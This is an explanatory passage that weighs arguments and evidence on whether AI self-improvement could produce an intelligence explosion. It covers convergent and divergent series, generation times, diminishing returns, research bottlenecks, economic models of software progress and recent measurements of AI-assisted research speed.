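Walsh (2016), in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, points out that a system could improve itself infinitely many times and still stay below a fixed limit. If its ability starts at 1 and the gains are a half, a quarter, an eighth and so on, its ability never exceeds 2. Walsh expected machines to surpass people within 30 or 40 years, but doubted that runaway growth in their intelligence would follow.

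Yampolskiy (2017), in *The Singularity May Be Near*, replies that shrinking gains can add up without limit, as in

$$1 + \tfrac12 + \tfrac13 + \tfrac14 + \dots = \infty$$

He is right, but this sum grows very slowly. It takes 12,367 terms to pass 10. If each term were one generation of AI and each generation took a month, passing 10 would take about a thousand years.

The length of each generation is therefore crucial, but the smooth equations leave it out. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) includes it by treating self-improvement as a series of separate steps. Ability becomes infinite in a finite time only if the gains add up without limit and the generations' total length is finite. If the first generation took one month and each later one took half as long as the one before, even Yampolskiy's series would become infinite within two months, though Walsh's would still never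 exceed 2.

With a fixed generation time, nothing can reach infinity in finite time, but growth can still become unmanageable. If the system in the earlier $r = 2$ case improves only at intervals of 0.1, $y$ is 6.1 at $t = 1$, where the smooth equation gives infinity. By $t = 1.5$ it has passed 16,000.

According to the paper, generation times are very unlikely to shrink towards zero. An AI can rewrite the software around a model in seconds, but designing a better training run takes months, and replacing today's chip-making technology could take decades. Once generations can't get any shorter, growth becomes exponential if each one multiplies ability by the same factor. That could still be alarming, since even research that ran only ten times as fast would produce a decade's progress every year.

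### Whether better minds are better designers

In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers defended a strong form of feedback he called the "proportionality thesis", in which any gain in a system's intelligence brings a proportional gain in its skill at designing other intelligent systems. If an AI that is 10 per cent more intelligent can design a successor that is 10 per cent more intelligent again, the gains compound.

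Chalmers called diminishing returns perhaps the most serious structural obstacle to runaway self-improvement. *Why AI may not foom* gives a useful way to judge how serious it is. Suppose every doubling of a system's ability lets it do research twice as fast. The pace of improvement then depends on how much more work each doubling takes than the one before.

| Work for each doubling, compared with the last | Time taken by successive doublings | Growth |
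|---|---|---|
| 3 times as much | 1, 1.5, 2.25, … | slower than exponential |
| 2 times as much | 1, 1, 1, … | exponential |
| 1.5 times as much | 1, 0.75, 0.56, … | infinitely many doublings by time 4 |

So gains slow only if the difficulty of finding improvements grows faster than the system's ability to find them.

Chalmers expected the opposite, that a 10 per cent gain would often produce a successor more than 10 per cent better. He cited Alan Turing, whose design abilities he thought were only slightly greater than an average person's. Turing nevertheless helped to design the computer, while most people designed nothing important. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, objects that this is a single case from the start of computing, when the easiest discoveries were still available. He adds that many of Turing's more intelligent contemporaries were far worse at designing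 machines. Both objections seem right, and the second also applies to AI, because a model can improve at law or medicine without becoming a better AI researcher.

Thorstad argues more broadly that explosive growth is an extraordinary claim and needs extraordinary evidence. Rapid growth often ends. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and his colleagues fitted a hyperbola to the world's population and found that the population would become infinite in 2026. Research also tends to get more expensive. A billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to over 40 approved drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s.

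These are good reasons not to assume that an explosion would continue through several orders of magnitude, which is the claim Thorstad disputes. They are weaker evidence about the next few doublings. Drug researchers did not become more capable with each drug they found, so the falling numbers show that the work got harder, but not whether feedback could have offset the added difficulty.

Thorstad also argues that exponential growth in computing power has brought at best linear performance gains in chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction. He wrote that nobody had supplied a plausible measure on which performance grew exponentially. METR's time horizon, first published a year later, is such a measure, but it too grows linearly if counted in doublings, so the argument depends heavily on the choice of scale.

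### Bottlenecks

François Chollet, who created the Keras software for building neural networks, accepts that systems can improve themselves but denies that this leads to an intelligence explosion. Crivello's *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants* reproduces the summary of Chollet's 2017 essay, in which he writes that such systems "tend to display linear or sigmoidal improvement", where sigmoidal means S-shaped. In AI Podcast's *François Chollet*, he argues that no system exists in isolation, so improving one part turns another part into the bottleneck. His main example is civilisation, which has used its knowledge to produce more knowledge for thousands of years and, in his view, has made only linear progress in solving problems.

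Crivello replies that the world's population and its output per person have both grown exponentially or faster. That is true, but output per person doesn't measure problem-solving directly, and the progress Chollet calls "linear" has no agreed unit either. Crivello's stronger reply is that skilled people are a bottleneck in AI research, and once one AI can do their work, a company can run a million copies.

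Arithmetic supports part of Chollet's case. If AI speeds up a fraction $p$ of the work by a factor $s$, and the work has to happen in sequence, the whole job speeds up by

$$\frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}$$

A programmer who spends 5 per cent of the day reading code works only about 5 per cent faster with a tool that makes reading instant. If AI makes nine-tenths of a research project instant, the project goes ten times as fast, and it can't go any faster until somebody speeds up the remaining tenth. Bottlenecks can therefore stop an explosion, but they may do so only after research is already running several times faster than before.

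### Returns to software research

For AI software, economists have a more specific version of the feedback equation. Let $A$ be algorithmic efficiency and $L$ the amount of research labour. The model is

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \delta\,L^{\lambda}A^{1-\beta}$$

Here $\delta$ is a constant. The exponent $\lambda$ is below one if researchers duplicate one another's work, and $\beta$ measures how much harder ideas become to find. If the number of human researchers is constant and $\beta$ is above zero, growth is slower than exponential.

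Now let AI do the research on a fixed stock of chips. Doubling efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so $L$ is proportional to $A$ and the equation becomes

$$\frac{dA}{dt} \propto A^{1+\lambda-\beta}$$

In this model, growth is faster than exponential if $\lambda$ is greater than $\beta$, so an explosion requires a ratio $\lambda/\beta$ above one. This ratio is how many times efficiency doubles over the long run each time research doubles. Plausible assumptions about research growth gave values from 0.7 to 2.7.

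Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) concludes that the evidence suggests feedback could overcome diminishing returns once AI automates AI research. Its model probably understates the possible gain in one respect, because it increases the number of AI researchers but not their intelligence.

The main objection is that researchers also need chips for experiments. Suppose labour and experimental compute matter equally, so that research effort is $\sqrt{L \times E}$, with $E$ fixed. Multiplying the researchers by 100 then raises effort only tenfold. The square root halves the effective $\lambda$, so a ratio of 1.5 doublings becomes 0.75, and growth slows instead of exploding. If every new idea needs a large experiment and clever design can't make experiments smaller, extra researchers achieve even less.

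Nobody has good evidence on which of these is closer to the truth. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried in 2025 to estimate how easily labour can replace experimental compute, but their findings were inconclusive. Past gains in efficiency also seem to have been larger for models trained with more compute, so a burst of new ideas might achieve little until companies could train bigger models.

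AI may also speed up only some kinds of software research. Suppose two processes each use half the compute in a training run, and AI makes one of them 100 times as efficient. The whole run becomes slightly less than twice as efficient, and further progress depends on the other process. Cunningham and colleagues call such episodes "growth spurts" and think AI progress is likely to include them.

More capable models bring in more revenue, which pays for more compute and data. This feedback loop is slower, but it could relieve the shortage of chips. Assuming a fixed number of chips is therefore reasonable for an explosion that takes months, but much less so for one that takes a decade.

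### Measurements of the loop

Cunningham and his colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, also made a rough estimate of how strong the feedback is now. By their estimate, progress would not yet speed up by itself if the number of human researchers and the supply of compute stopped growing. METR, which studies the risks of such an acceleration and employs Cunningham, supported the work financially.

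They assume that research effort triples every year, that algorithmic efficiency also triples, and that ability rises by 6.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) each time effective compute grows by a factor of $e$, about 2.7. Better algorithms then add $6.5 \ln 3$, or about 7 points a year. For the loop to sustain itself, those 7 points must increase research effort as much as outside investment does now. The gain needed from each point is

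$$\frac{\ln 3}{6.5 \ln 3} \approx 0.15$$

or about 15 per cent. For the actual gain, they use a survey in which Anthropic's engineers said that Claude made them four times as productive. Claude had improved by 16 points since February 2025, when they assume it gave no benefit, so each point was worth

$$\frac{\ln 4}{16} \approx 0.09$$

or about 9 per cent.

That is below the threshold, but the threshold changes a lot with the assumptions.

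| Assumption changed | Gain needed per ECI point |
|---|---|
| None | 15% |
| Research effort only doubles each year | 10% |
| Research effort grows fivefold each year | 23% |
| Algorithms improve tenfold each year | 7% |

The last row would reverse their conclusion, and one estimate they cite does put algorithmic progress at tenfold a year. That estimate is hard to reconcile with their other figures, because algorithms would then account for 15 ECI points a year, about as much as the whole recent rise, which leaves nothing for the growth in training compute to contribute.

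The 9 per cent is probably too high as an average. Anthropic has a commercial interest in reports that Claude is useful, and people often misjudge how much time a tool saves them. In a METR survey, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. A twofold gain over the same 16 points comes to 4 per cent per point. Engineering labour is also one input to research among several, so making engineers four times as productive doesn't multiply research effort by four.

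But the benefit per point could have risen recently without showing in an average over 16 points. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last 8 points, each would have been worth 17 per cent, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and his colleagues think the benefit per point is growing, and do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

The companies' own figures are also rising. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Anthropic compared its models' research decisions with those of its staff. The models released in 2025 made the better decision half of the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did so 64 per cent of the time in April 2026. Neither figure measures how much research sped up, and OpenAI's mainly measures spending on agents. Both companies also benefit from appearing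 to be ahead.

METR found that Anthropic's models had lately improved 1.9 times as fast as before, mostly because of AI. This is better evidence that the loop matters, but it doesn't show that the loop could sustain itself, because Anthropic's other inputs were still growing. Naam read OpenAI's records as showing that agents' progress on real research work fell well short of METR's trend, which is another reason for caution.

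Even a precise measurement above the threshold would not establish that an explosion had begun. According to *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, whether growth becomes infinite depends on the whole future course of returns and generation times, which no measurement over a limited period can reveal. If ability grew by 10 per cent one month, 20 per cent the next and 30 per cent the month after, and the pattern continued, growth would be faster than any exponential but would never become infinite. The paper suggests requiring AI companies to report their generation times, especially for the main training run and for reinforcement learning, because a lower limit on those times would cap the speed of the loop.
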